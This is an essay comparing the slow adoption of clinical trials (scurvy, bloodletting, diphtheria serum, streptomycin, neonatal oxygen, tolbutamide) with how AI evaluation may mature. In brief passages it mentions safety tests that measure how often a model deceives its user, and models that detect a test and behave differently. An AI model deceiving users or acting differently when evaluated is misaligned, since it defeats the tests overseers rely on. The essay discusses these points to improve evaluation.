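# What the slow adoption of clinical trials suggests about how AI evaluation will mature

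## What do clinical trials and AI evaluations have in common?

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that measures whether a medical treatment works and what harm it does. An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it behaves. The system is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both trials and evaluations give outsiders some reason beyond the maker's word to believe a claim about a product. Medicine took about two centuries to get from the first planned comparisons of treatments to the modern trial, and decades more to build registers, reporting rules and laws around it. AI evaluation is much younger. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards institute NIST ran until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only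 beginning to emerge".

### The parts of a trial

Suppose a company has a new tablet for migraine. A doctor gives it to 100 patients during an attack, and two hours later 60 of them are free of pain. Migraines also pass on their own, so the doctor can't tell from these patients alone how many would have recovered without the tablet. The doctor needs a comparison group of similar patients who do not get the tablet. A test with such a group is called a controlled trial. The comparison group may get the usual treatment, no treatment, or a placebo (a tablet with no active ingredient).

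A doctor testing a new tablet recruits 200 patients and gives half of them the tablet and half a placebo. If the doctor chooses who gets which, the milder cases may end up with the new tablet, and it will look better than it is. Randomisation assigns patients by chance instead. The two groups may still differ at the start, even in traits that nobody thought to measure, but any such difference comes from luck, and statisticians can calculate how much luck is likely to matter. The nurse who enrols patients must also not know which group the next one will join (allocation concealment). A nurse who knew could undo the randomisation by holding back a very sick patient until a place with the new tablet came up.

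After patients are assigned to treatments, blinding keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received which one. Patients who know they have the real drug may report relief because they expect it, and a doctor who knows may ask about their pain more hopefully. Blinding is easy here because the two tablets look and taste the same. In a comparison of surgery with physiotherapy, patients will know which they received, but the person who assesses their recovery doesn't have to.

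The endpoint is the outcome by which the trial judges the treatment. "Feeling better" is too loose. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, requires researchers to state what they measured, how they analysed it, how they combined the patients' results and which time point they used. For the migraine tablet, the endpoint might be the share of patients who rate their pain as zero two hours after swallowing it. The company has to fix the endpoint in advance. Otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and report the one that makes the tablet look good.

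If 60 of the 100 patients on the new tablet are free of pain at two hours, compared with 45 of the 100 on placebo, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the tablet probably helps, but the size of the benefit is still very uncertain. The first doctor also saw 60 recoveries in 100 patients, and about three quarters of them would probably have happened with a placebo.

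Doctors have run trials of roughly this form since a British test of the antibiotic streptomycin, published in 1948. Hopewell and colleagues call well-designed and properly run randomised trials the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare. They add that trials with inadequate methods tend to exaggerate those benefits, so the word "randomised" in a title is little evidence that a trial is reliable.

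### The kinds of AI evaluation

The most familiar kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. A benchmark might consist of 500 chemistry questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share it gets right. When a task has many acceptable answers, a grader, often another language model, scores the response using a rubric. Most benchmarks are capability evaluations, which test what a system can do.

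A safety evaluation tests whether a system does harm or would help someone do it. Testers may send a model a few hundred requests for help with a crime and count how many it refuses. They may also measure a propensity, such as how often a model deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task. In red-teaming, experts try to provoke failures by any means they can think of. This finds weaknesses well but measures them poorly, because the result depends on who the experts were and how long they tried.

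An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system and leave the others with an alternative, such as ordinary internet search, then set both groups the same task. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute applied it to help for people with bad intentions, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the word a misnomer because it implies a gain, while the measured effect can be zero or negative.

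The result of any of these tests depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model that fails a set of sums may pass once the testers let it run code. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or poor elicitation, much as a failed drug trial may mean that the drug is useless or that the dose was too small. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises graders to always apply the same scoring rules to every model, but notes that testers may need to adapt the prompts to each model to find out what it is capable of. It also warns that testers can tune their prompts so closely to one test that the score overstates the model's ability.

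Developers usually publish their evaluation results in a system card (some call it a model card or model report) that accompanies a new model. It is AI's closest equivalent to a published trial report, and the company that made the product writes it.

Many organisations besides developers run or read evaluations. The International Network, which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, organisations independent of the developers whose AI systems they test. NIST has a voluntary testing programme that gives models data they have not seen before, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists buyers, regulators, investors and the press among the readers of evaluations. Buyers use scores as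 a stand-in for qualities they cannot check themselves. Regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly either, so they rely on public results, audits and accident reports. Developers with high scores attract money, and they adjust their training to raise the scores further. An AI model may well change in response to the benchmark used to test it, unlike a migraine, which does not change in response to a trial's endpoint.

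### Effects on people and behaviour of systems

The migraine trial estimated the tablet's effect by comparing how many people recovered with it and without it. A benchmark score instead measures how a model performs under particular prompts and a particular scoring rule. If a model answers 80% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, the score doesn't show how using it would affect patients, because no patients took part and nobody measured what would have happened without the model. The closest equivalent in drug development is a laboratory measurement, such as how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme. Such measurements are useful, but drug developers don't treat them as evidence that patients get better.

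Paskov and colleagues point out that current evaluation methods, such as benchmarks, largely compare AI systems with each other. That may be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but a hospital deciding whether to use any model at all needs a comparison with doctors who work without one.

Of the main kinds of AI evaluation, only uplift studies in which researchers randomly assign access to a model are trials in the strict sense. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, 15 of which were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model. Seven of the 16 examined whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. In those studies, unlike in most trials, a large effect is bad news and the developer would be glad to find none. Technology companies also run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a new version of a product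 and compare them with users of the old one. These are also randomised experiments on people, but companies usually run them to choose between versions of a product, based on outcomes such as engagement or revenue.

The result of a randomized trial may not extend beyond the outcomes it measured or the conditions it tested. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries cut the time clinicians spend on paperwork. That result does not establish that the summaries preserve the clinical meaning of the notes or that patients are as safe as before. Similarly, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis provides evidence for the combination of model, doctors and working routine that the researchers tested. If the benefit came from specialists catching the model's mistakes, a clinic without specialists cannot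 count on the same benefit.

Not every AI evaluation should become a trial. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can act without a human participant, whereas a drug does nothing until someone takes it. One well-documented success is enough to show that an agent can break into a certain kind of server, so a comparison group would add nothing. Problems arise when people use descriptions of a system's behaviour to answer questions about its effects, such as whether students learn more, patients recover, or an amateur gets closer to a biological weapon.

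### Who has drawn the comparison, and why

The broadest attempt to learn from older fields is *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at several universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. The paper argues that companies, buyers and governments rely on static benchmarks for decisions that benchmarks cannot support, such as whether a product is safe for a given group of users. It draws three lessons from medicines, cars and aircraft.

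In both fields, measurements must track what happens in the real world, before and after release. Drug developers test in stages so that they expose few people to an unknown risk, and reporting continues once a drug is on sale. The US database of suspected vaccine reactions helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. The survey stops in December 2023, so it shows where the field started but is a poor guide to the present.

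They also argue that a field has to keep refining its measures. Efforts to improve car safety first focused on bad drivers, then on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. AI benchmarks could change in the same way. For example, if programmers often misunderstand and misapply working code, a benchmark that tests whether code runs should also test whether people can read it.

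The remaining lesson is that institutions need funding. Weidinger and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration and to the chemist Harvey Wiley, who fed suspect preservatives to volunteers known as the Poison Squad. Their chronology is loose, since they trace the agency to a law of 1938, but Wiley began those experiments in 1902, at the Department of Agriculture. The point about funding is better supported. In 2022, running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Researchers could run earlier language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. Shared templates are cheaper and can still change developers' habits. After the model card template included results broken down by demographic group, more developers began to produce them.

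Work from 2026 borrows from medicine more narrowly. Paskov and colleagues ask which assumptions behind randomised trials fail when the treatment is a language model that its developer may update halfway through the study. Others have drafted guidelines for such trials, building on medical checklists. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, takes a method that medical statisticians use to decide whether a quick measurement can replace a slow one, and applies it at Spotify to decide whether a better test score justifies releasing a product change without an A/B test. Dave and colleagues focus on institutions, treating the independent review and monitoring of clinical research as a model for AI. They call the analogy imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint.

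Most of this work takes medicine's tools as they are now. Medicine acquired them separately, often against resistance, so it makes sense to look for them in AI evaluation one at a time. The first is controls, where the question is whether anyone measures what happens without the AI system and decides by chance who gets it. The second is outcomes, and whether a test score stands for what people care about. The third is blinding, which is different in AI because the model itself may detect the test and behave differently. The other three go beyond the single experiment. Reporting determines whether outsiders hear of bad results and can check the good ones. Reviewers then have to weigh many studies of unequal quality against each other. Finally, the law can determine who has to test and who has the power to refuse a product that fails.

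## Why did two centuries pass between the first comparisons and the first modern trial?

The idea of a controlled trial is much older than the practice. The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed dividing patients into two groups by casting lots and comparing two treatments. *Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials* dates the proposal to 1662 and counts it among the earliest calls to randomise. No record survives of anyone taking it up. In 1744 the English physician Thomas Reeve proposed a "fair experiment" on tar water, which Bishop George Berkeley was promoting as a remedy for almost every illness. *'A Defence of Physick'* (Cooper and Cooper, 2025) recounts that Reeve wanted 20 patients of the same age, sex, constitution and way of life, treated at the same time and place, half of them with tar water. A naval surgeon later reported running a test of this kind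 in 1747.

### Lind and the lemons

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, surgeon on the British warship *Salisbury*, picked 12 sailors with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same basic diet. Lind split them into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other had recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the rest.

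By his own account, Lind chose which men got which remedy and gave the sea water to two of the sickest, so that remedy started at a disadvantage. He also reported scurvy in 80 of the 350 men on board, but Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, found almost no sickness recorded in the muster roll until the ship returned to Plymouth in June. Sutton suspects that the navy discouraged captains from recording illness, while others have alleged that Lind made the trial up.

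The navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795. Lind had not presented his trial as clear proof that it worked, although the popular story is that complacent admirals ignored such a proof for half a century. The trial takes up four of the 450 pages in his *Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) and has no subheading. According to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*, he never clearly states that citrus juice cures scurvy. He believed that faulty digestion caused the disease and that foul air and lack of exercise made it worse. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that, for someone with these beliefs, the trial was far less decisive than it looks to readers who know about vitamin C.

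Lind's practical advice did more damage. Fresh fruit rots at sea, so he recommended heating the juice almost to boiling for several hours, until the juice of 12 dozen lemons fitted into a quart bottle. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C. Later observers who tried this syrup, called "rob", saw no benefit, and the navy came to regard it as useless and expensive. Nobody knew why lemons worked, so nobody could see that the syrup was not equivalent to the fruit Lind had tested.

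A rival remedy, an infusion of malt, did have a theory behind it. David Macbride promoted it because he believed scurvy was a form of putrefaction. Malt was also cheap and kept well. James Cook praised it after a voyage of more than three years on which illness killed only one of his 118 men. But Cook's crews also ate fresh vegetables whenever they could get them, so their good health was poor evidence for malt. Cook had the support of Sir John Pringle, the king's physician and president of the Royal Society, who had far higher standing than a naval surgeon (Tröhler 2003, James Lind Library).

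Lind could by then have settled the matter. He ran the naval hospital at Haslar, where he saw 1,146 cases of scurvy in his first two years. He tested remedies under strict conditions, locking patients away from all fruit and vegetables, but he published no numerical results. For example, he gave malt to 130 patients for two weeks and reported mainly that it was nourishing and they liked it.

The navy's change of policy owed more to experience with whole fleets. Naval surgeons, among them Gilbert Blane, collected figures on sickness during the American War of Independence. In 1793, on Blane's advice, a fleet left for India with plenty of lemon juice preserved in alcohol, and reached Madras after 19 weeks without scurvy. Blane, by then on the navy's medical board, persuaded the Admiralty to issue lemon juice. During the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars, Haslar hospital received two cases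 of scurvy. The voyage to Madras had no comparison group, so it was a weaker experiment than the one on the *Salisbury*, but it used juice that still worked, and Blane had a say in the decision.

### Louis and the Paris debates

In the early nineteenth century the Paris doctor François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and that leeches on the skin above the organ would relieve them. In 1833 France imported 42 million leeches. Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis, a hospital physician, doubted the theory and went back through years of his own case records. According to Morabia's *The bloodletting controversy*, in the James Lind Library, Louis selected 77 previously healthy patients with clear-cut pneumonia. Doctors had bled 41 of them within the first four days of the illness and the other 36 between the fifth day and the ninth. In a result Louis called "startling and apparently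 absurd", 44% of those bled early died, compared with 25% of those bled late.

Louis's study was weak evidence about bloodletting. Every patient was bled, so the figures could not show whether bleeding was better or worse than no bleeding. Nobody had assigned the patients to early or late treatment, and the groups differed. Nearly twice as many patients over 50 were bled on the first day as at a later period, and Louis acknowledged that their age must have affected the death rate. Patients also had to survive six days to be bled on the seventh. Louis recognized that the late group might already have passed the worst of the illness, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups. He found no difference, but he could compare only what was in his notes.

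The groups were also small. The gap of 19 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 40, so chance alone could plausibly explain it. Patients bled early were ill for three days less on average, and Louis went on recommending bleeding for severe inflammation of important organs. Morabia finds the effect of Louis's book on practice hard to assess, because Broussais's theories were losing support before it appeared in 1835.

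His opponents mostly objected to using averages at all. The argument had begun over bladder stones. The surgeon Jean Civiale had collected figures on 5,715 operations to cut the stone out, with 1,141 deaths, and 257 to crush it inside the bladder, with 6 deaths. In 1835 a commission of the Academy of Sciences reviewed his figures in a report, *Statistical research on conditions caused by calculi*. The commission noted, fairly, that crushing was dangerous or impossible in many patients, so the two groups were not alike. It also argued more generally that statistics strips a man of his individuality and reduces him to a fraction of the species, whereas a doctor always has a single patient to treat and can't work out from a mortality table when that patient will die.

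Two years later the Academy of Medicine debated Louis's method. Benigno Risueño d'Amador, a clinician from Montpellier, spoke against it over seven sessions. He argued that counting would turn medicine into a lottery, and that if doctors followed whatever worked for the majority, the minority would suffer (Tröhler, 2020, *The French road to Gavarret's clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2*).

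D'Amador was right that a doctor can't be sure from a group's death rate what will happen to one patient. But a doctor who relies on experience is also reasoning from earlier patients, whom he remembers imperfectly and has never counted. Louis had made much the same reply, writing that no two cases are identical and that this difficulty affects every method that might replace counting.

Jules Gavarret, a young doctor who had studied mathematics, followed the debates and thought both sides had missed something. Louis's supporters treated an observed death rate as if it were exact. In 1840 Gavarret published a textbook, *Principes généraux de statistique médicale*, that showed how far luck could move it. Huth, in an essay for the James Lind Library, translates a worked example. Of 500 patients "chosen at random" for one treatment, 100 die. Of 500 on another, 150 die. The difference is 10 percentage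 points. In modern notation, for death rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ patients, Gavarret's limit of error is

2 × √( 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ),

which comes to 7.7 points here. The observed difference is larger, so the first treatment really is better. Gavarret told doctors to disregard any difference below the limit. His standard was stricter than the usual one today, since he wanted odds of 212 to 1 that a difference was not due to chance. By his rule, Louis's 77 pneumonia patients would have needed a gap of about 30 points. Gavarret advised having at least 200 patients in each group, and preferably 300.

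Few physicians outside Germany took notice. Armand Trousseau, one of the most prominent clinicians in Paris, complained in 1861 that the numerical method "transforms the physician into a clerk". The physiologist Claude Bernard believed that every effect in nature has a precise cause, which animal experiments could uncover, and he saw statistics as a stopgap until they did. Even so, he accepted that comparative experiments had by then shown the benefit of bleeding pneumonia patients to be an illusion.

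### Fibiger's alternate days

By the 1890s laboratory medicine had produced a treatment for diphtheria with a good theory behind it. The bacteria release a poison, and serum from immunised horses neutralises it. In 1894 Émile Roux of the Pasteur Institute and his colleagues reported on 300 children treated with serum, whose death rate was about half that of untreated children. The newspaper *Le Figaro* launched an appeal that raised more than 612,000 francs. But *From Bacterial Poisons to Toxins* explains that the untreated children had been in another hospital, and that some physicians were not convinced. The other hospital might have admitted sicker children.

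The Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger compared patients within one hospital. His chief in Copenhagen had already tried giving serum to every second patient but ran into practical difficulties, so Fibiger switched treatments by the day. From May 1896 to May 1897, patients who arrived on one day received serum as well as the usual care, and those who arrived the next day received only the usual care. He included only patients in whom he had found diphtheria bacteria. According to *Diphtheria antitoxin treatment*, 8 of the 239 patients who received serum died, compared with 30 of the 245 who did not. If the serum had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000.

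But anyone who knew the date could work out which treatment a new patient would get. A family doctor might wait a day before sending in a very sick child, and the hospital could send a mild case home one day and admit a similar one the next. Even a little of this could ruin the comparison. If the serum had done nothing, about 19 of the 38 deaths should have fallen in each group. Shifting 11 dying children from serum days to other days would have been enough to produce Fibiger's result.

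In *Om serumbehandling af difteri* (1898), Fibiger reported the cases that broke the rotation. Three patients with mild disease refused the serum. Two sicker patients who arrived on days without serum got it because their parents and the referring doctor insisted. Near the end, the hospital gave serum to a couple of seriously ill patients out of turn because the staff now considered its benefit proven. Fibiger left all of these patients out of his figures. This removed mild cases from the serum group and severe ones from the comparison group, so it probably made the serum look slightly worse than it was. These exceptions do little to weaken the result, but no one can check whether other patients never reached the hospital because of which day it was.

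*The advent of fair treatment allocation schedules* (Chalmers, Dukan and colleagues, 2011) shows that other doctors used alternation to form comparable groups during the half century before 1948. It disputes histories that trace the modern trial only to statistical theory.

### Patulin and streptomycin

Chalmers (2013) judges in *The UK Medical Research Council and clinical trials, 1934-1960* that Britain's Medical Research Council contributed little to trial methods before the 1940s and an exceptional amount between 1944 and 1960. One of its early successes was a trial of patulin, a substance made by a mould, which a small wartime study had suggested cured the common cold. In 1943 and 1944 the Council tested it on more than a thousand office and factory workers with colds, giving a comparison group an inactive solution. Nurses handed out coded bottles in strict rotation, and neither the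 patients nor their doctors knew which codes stood for the drug. The order was predictable, but nobody could use it to work out who would get patulin without knowing the code. Patulin turned out to be useless against colds.

Codes of this kind would not work for streptomycin, an antibiotic discovered in 1944. Patients needed injections every day for months, and the Council chose to compare the drug with bed rest alone, the standard treatment for tuberculosis of the lungs. Everyone on the ward would know who was getting the drug. Under a simple rotation, they would also know which treatment the next patient would get.

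Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician who designed the allocation, therefore made the order unpredictable. He assigned treatments using tables of random numbers and put each assignment in a sealed envelope. The central office opened the next envelope only after doctors had accepted a patient as suitable for the trial. The card inside was marked S for streptomycin or C for control. Prabhu (2022), in *6 historic experiments that helped pave the way for modern clinical research*, adds that the experts who read the X-rays did not know which treatment the patients had received.

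This was allocation concealment, Hill's main reason for randomising. *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials Part 2* (Matthews, 2026) reproduces his explanation. Hill worried that doctors might favour one group without noticing, and that conscientious doctors might overcorrect for fear of being biased, which he thought could do just as much harm.

Hill knew the work of Ronald Fisher, who had developed the statistical theory of randomisation. But according to Part 1 of Matthews's history, Hill did not value randomisation in medicine for "any esoteric statistical reason". Matthews considers this a mistake. Hill believed to the end of his life that strict alternation would amount to random assignment, but this is true only if patients arrive in random order. If married couples came to a clinic together and the husband usually signed in first, alternation could put most of the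 men in one group, even if the doctors were honest.

The trial also needed a group of tuberculosis patients who would go without a promising drug. Britain was short of money after the war, and the government could afford streptomycin for only 55 patients (Park, Grais and colleagues, 2021, *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*). Most patients would have gone without it even if the Council had not run a trial, and drawing lots was at least a fair way to share the supply. Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, write that the shortage made the ethical concerns about a control group immaterial.

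They also explain why the Council needed one. Tuberculosis of the brain lining killed nearly everyone who had it, so doctors could credit the drug with any survivors. Tuberculosis of the lungs took many different courses and sometimes receded on its own, so doctors could not be sure that the drug had caused an improvement. Large American studies had this problem, including one that eventually enrolled more than 7,000 patients.

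The British trial had 107 patients, 55 on streptomycin and 52 on bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the patients on streptomycin (7%) and 14 of the others (27%) had died. X-rays showed considerable improvement in 51% of the patients on streptomycin and 8% of the others. The trial also showed that the bacteria often became resistant to the drug. In its next trial the Council added a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid. Resistance appeared in 70% of patients on streptomycin alone and in at most 9% of those who took both. The Council kept the same design from one trial to the next, so it could compare the results directly.

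### What held trials back

The cases give only limited support to the idea that a lack of statistics was the main obstacle. If it had been, a young field such as AI evaluation could expect to avoid most of medicine's delay, because the methods are now in textbooks. Louis did lack a way to tell a real difference from chance, but Gavarret supplied one within five years, and hardly any French doctors used it. Nor did statistical theory bring about the 1948 trial. The Royal Statistical Society's *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* cites a chapter by Iain Chalmers whose title states that theory was not why the Council randomised.

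The lack of a theory to explain why citrus cured scurvy mattered a great deal. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* lists puzzles that kept the remedy in dispute long after 1795, such as why juice stopped working after contact with copper and why lemons worked better than limes. But having a theory didn't guarantee that a treatment worked, since malt and leeches both had one. Theory mainly affected how readily doctors believed a result. The diphtheria serum, which had a convincing explanation, won wide public support based on a comparison between two hospitals.

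Respect for experience and rank was a more persistent obstacle. It helped Cook and Pringle prevail over Lind's evidence, and it was central to the case against Louis. A hundred years after the Paris debates, Hill left the word "randomization" out of the first edition of his statistics textbook. He later recalled that he was trying to win doctors over to controlled trials in their simplest form and "might have scared them off".

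The cases suggest that a lack of organisation was the main obstacle to trials in the century after Gavarret. Few doctors could find 400 patients with the same disease, let alone treat them all by one protocol. Louis had needed years to collect 77. Fibiger managed 484 in a year because diphtheria was common and one hospital took in many of the cases. But having many patients was not enough, as Lind's years at Haslar show. Someone also had to decide in advance who would get which treatment, make the doctors keep to it and publish the counts. The Medical Research Council could do this across several hospitals, partly because it controlled the supply of streptomycin for the trial. A doctor who wanted a patient to have a chance of getting the drug through the trial had to accept the treatment assigned in Hill's envelopes. When a drug is plentiful, doctors can prescribe it outside a trial, so the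 organisers must persuade them to leave the choice to chance.

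## Why did doctors resist trials, and what changed their practice?

After 1948, doctors who refused to take part in trials gave four main reasons. They said that it was wrong to withhold a promising treatment, that an experienced clinician already knew what worked, that patients differed too much for an average result to guide any one patient's care, and that trials were slow and expensive. Each objection came up in a famous dispute, and later evidence shows how far it was justified.

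### Oxygen for premature babies

In 1941 the Boston paediatrician Stewart Clifford visited a three-month-old girl, born prematurely, and found that she probably could not see. A grey membrane seemed to cover the back of each lens. The disease, retrolental fibroplasia, soon became an epidemic. By 1953 it had blinded about 10,000 children, 7,000 of them born in the United States, according to Neonatology on the Web's *Retrolental Fibroplasia*. Doctors proposed more than 50 causes and tested four of them in prospective trials.

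In *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia*, Silverman describes how his experience as a New York paediatrician misled him. In 1950 he and his colleagues gave the hormone ACTH to a baby with early signs of retrolental fibroplasia. The baby's eyes improved, got worse when the doctors lowered the dose, and recovered when they raised it again. The hospital then treated 31 infants, and 25 of them went home with normal eyes. At another hospital, which did not use ACTH, six of seven infants went blind.

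Most doctors would have stopped there, but Silverman's group knew of two babies who had recovered without treatment, so they ran a randomised trial. About a third of the infants on ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of the control group, and more of the treated infants died. Doctors later learned that about three quarters of infants with early signs recover on their own. At that rate, about 23 of the 31 would have gone home with normal eyes without treatment.

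Doctors gradually began to suspect oxygen. Hospitals were giving premature babies high concentrations of it for weeks, even when they looked well, because doctors feared that an unnoticed shortage would damage the brain. In Washington, Leroy Hoeck and Arnall Patz asked for $4,000 to compare high and low oxygen. Reviewers of the application worried that the two doctors would "kill a lot of babies by anoxia to test a wild idea". The nurses shared this worry, and at night some of them turned on the oxygen for babies in the low group, then turned it off before they left in the morning. Neonatology on the Web reports that severe disease developed in 7 of the 28 babies on high oxygen and in none of the 37 on low oxygen. But the doctors had assigned babies to the groups alternately, and their paper gave no survival figures, so it could not show whether low oxygen had caused more deaths.

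In early 1953 paediatricians and eye specialists met to discuss a larger trial. Most wanted one. A minority thought the evidence against oxygen was already strong enough to make a trial unjustified and even immoral. A few others thought limiting oxygen was wrong, since babies might die or suffer brain damage.

When people object to the same trial for opposite reasons, their disagreement is good evidence of equipoise, or real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Equipoise is the usual answer to the complaint that a trial withholds a promising treatment. If nobody knows which treatment is better, a patient loses nothing predictable by being assigned to one at random. Individual doctors may still have strong hunches. Equipoise is usually taken to require only that well-informed doctors disagree, because few trials could recruit if every participating doctor had to be undecided.

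The organisers designed the trial to put few babies at risk. For the first three months, 18 hospitals gave routine oxygen to one baby in three and restricted oxygen to the other two. A central office assigned each baby by telegram, in random order within each set of three. If restricted oxygen had not raised the death rate by the end of the three months, all later babies would receive restricted oxygen. Only 68 babies entered the routine group. Among the babies whose eyes doctors could follow up, 12 of 53 on routine oxygen (23%) developed scarring, compared with 35 of 533 on restricted oxygen (7%). Most of the restricted group enrolled after randomisation had ended, which weakens the comparison a little.

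Kinsey, the biochemist who coordinated the trial, announced the results in September 1954. The day the leading incubator company learned of them, its president wrote to every hospital using its machines to recommend removing a small float that let the oxygen concentration rise. Within a year most hospitals had changed their practice, and the epidemic ended.

But the trial had admitted only babies who had survived their first 48 hours, and most deaths among premature babies happen before then. The organisers had argued that early deaths would provide no evidence about eye damage, and the rule also helped to placate the nurses. The trial therefore gave no evidence that restricting oxygen was safe in the first two days, as the paediatrician Harry Gordon pointed out in print. Kinsey objected that health departments were setting a ceiling of 40% oxygen, although the trial had found no safe concentration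 and had linked the risk to how long a baby received oxygen. Neonatology on the Web reports that both warnings were largely ignored. Malpractice suits over blindness then gave doctors another reason to keep to the ceiling.

At Johns Hopkins Hospital, 8% of premature babies died in their first week in 1944–48, when oxygen was plentiful, and 13% did in 1954–58, after it was restricted. The physiologist Kenneth Cross later estimated that England and Wales had about 700 more deaths a year than the earlier trend predicted, or about 16 for each child whose sight the restriction saved. Neonatology on the Web calls this impossible to prove, and Silverman notes that hospitals had begun giving premature babies some dangerous drugs in the same years. Still, the nurses may well have been right to fear for babies in their first two days of life, which the trial left out, although they were wrong about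 what oxygen did to the eyes.

### Tolbutamide and the diabetes specialists

In the late 1950s a US congressman's daughter started taking tolbutamide, a tablet that lowers blood sugar. Soon afterwards her father asked the diabetes specialist Max Miller whether controlling blood sugar prevented the complications of diabetes, and Miller told him that nobody knew. Meinert's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* traces the first large diabetes trial to this conversation. The National Institutes of Health funded the trial, in which 12 clinics randomised 1,027 patients to tolbutamide, a second drug called phenformin, one of two insulin regimes, or placebo.

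By 1969, 26 of the 204 patients on tolbutamide (12.7%) had died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 10 of the 205 on placebo (4.9%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about five times in a thousand. Even so, the investigators split 13 to 12 when they first voted on whether to stop the drug.

These figures also show why experience was a poor guide. A doctor with 100 such patients on tolbutamide might see 13 cardiovascular deaths over several years instead of 5. Older people with diabetes often die of heart disease, and nothing about an individual death would suggest that the tablet had caused it.

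The investigators handled the announcement badly. The news appeared on a financial wire in May 1970, but the full paper was not published until November. Tolbutamide made up nearly half of all prescriptions for diabetes tablets at the time, and frightened patients called their doctors, who did not yet have the paper. Meinert, who was deputy director of the trial's coordinating centre, believes most doctors had rejected the study before they could read it.

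That November, leading specialists formed the Committee on the Care of the Diabetic to fight the warning label that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned. In 1972 a court blocked the label at their request. An appeals court lifted the order the next year and sent the case back to the agency, which waited for a statistical review and later audited the death records. The committee also sued for the trial's raw data and lost in the Supreme Court in 1980, although since 1977 the investigators had offered a listing for every patient. The warning appeared in 1984, 13 years after the FDA had proposed it. By then, Meinert writes, many doctors had moved on to other kinds of drug.

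The critics' scientific case, which Tattersall summarises in *The first of the mega trials*, was that patients differ. More of the tolbutamide patients had angina or abnormal heart traces at the start. The clinics with the sickest patients had the most deaths. Only 26% of participants stayed on their assigned treatment throughout. One critic calculated that if the investigators had misclassified three deaths in each group, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

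Some of these criticisms rest on a misunderstanding of randomisation. Chance can easily put more patients with angina in one group, and the calculation of five in a thousand already allows for that. When patients abandon their assigned treatment, the groups usually look more alike, so this is unlikely to have caused a false alarm. The FDA's audit found no major discrepancies in the causes of death. But the critics were right that 36 deaths were a small basis for a warning about a whole class of drugs. Counting deaths from all causes, 30 patients died on tolbutamide and about 20 in each of the other groups, a difference that chance could easily explain.

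Later trials have not settled whether tolbutamide and related drugs are safe. A large British trial found no cardiovascular harm from related drugs after ten years of treatment, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of dipeptidyl peptidase-4 inhibitors*. But *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* cites one pooled analysis of 115 trials that found 22% higher odds of death with this class, and another of 72 trials that found no significant difference. Critics of the original tolbutamide trial said much less about its other result, that the drug did not prolong life. Doctors had prescribed it for years because they assumed that lowering blood sugar must help.

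The American Diabetes Association initially accepted the findings, but by 1979 it opposed any government restriction based on them. Its paper *The UGDP Controversy* pointed out that the trial had used one fixed dose, whereas doctors adjust the dose to the patient, and argued for leaving the choice of drug to each physician's judgement. The point about the dose was fair, but none of the doctors who adjusted doses had compared their patients' death rates with those of similar patients on diet alone.

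### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

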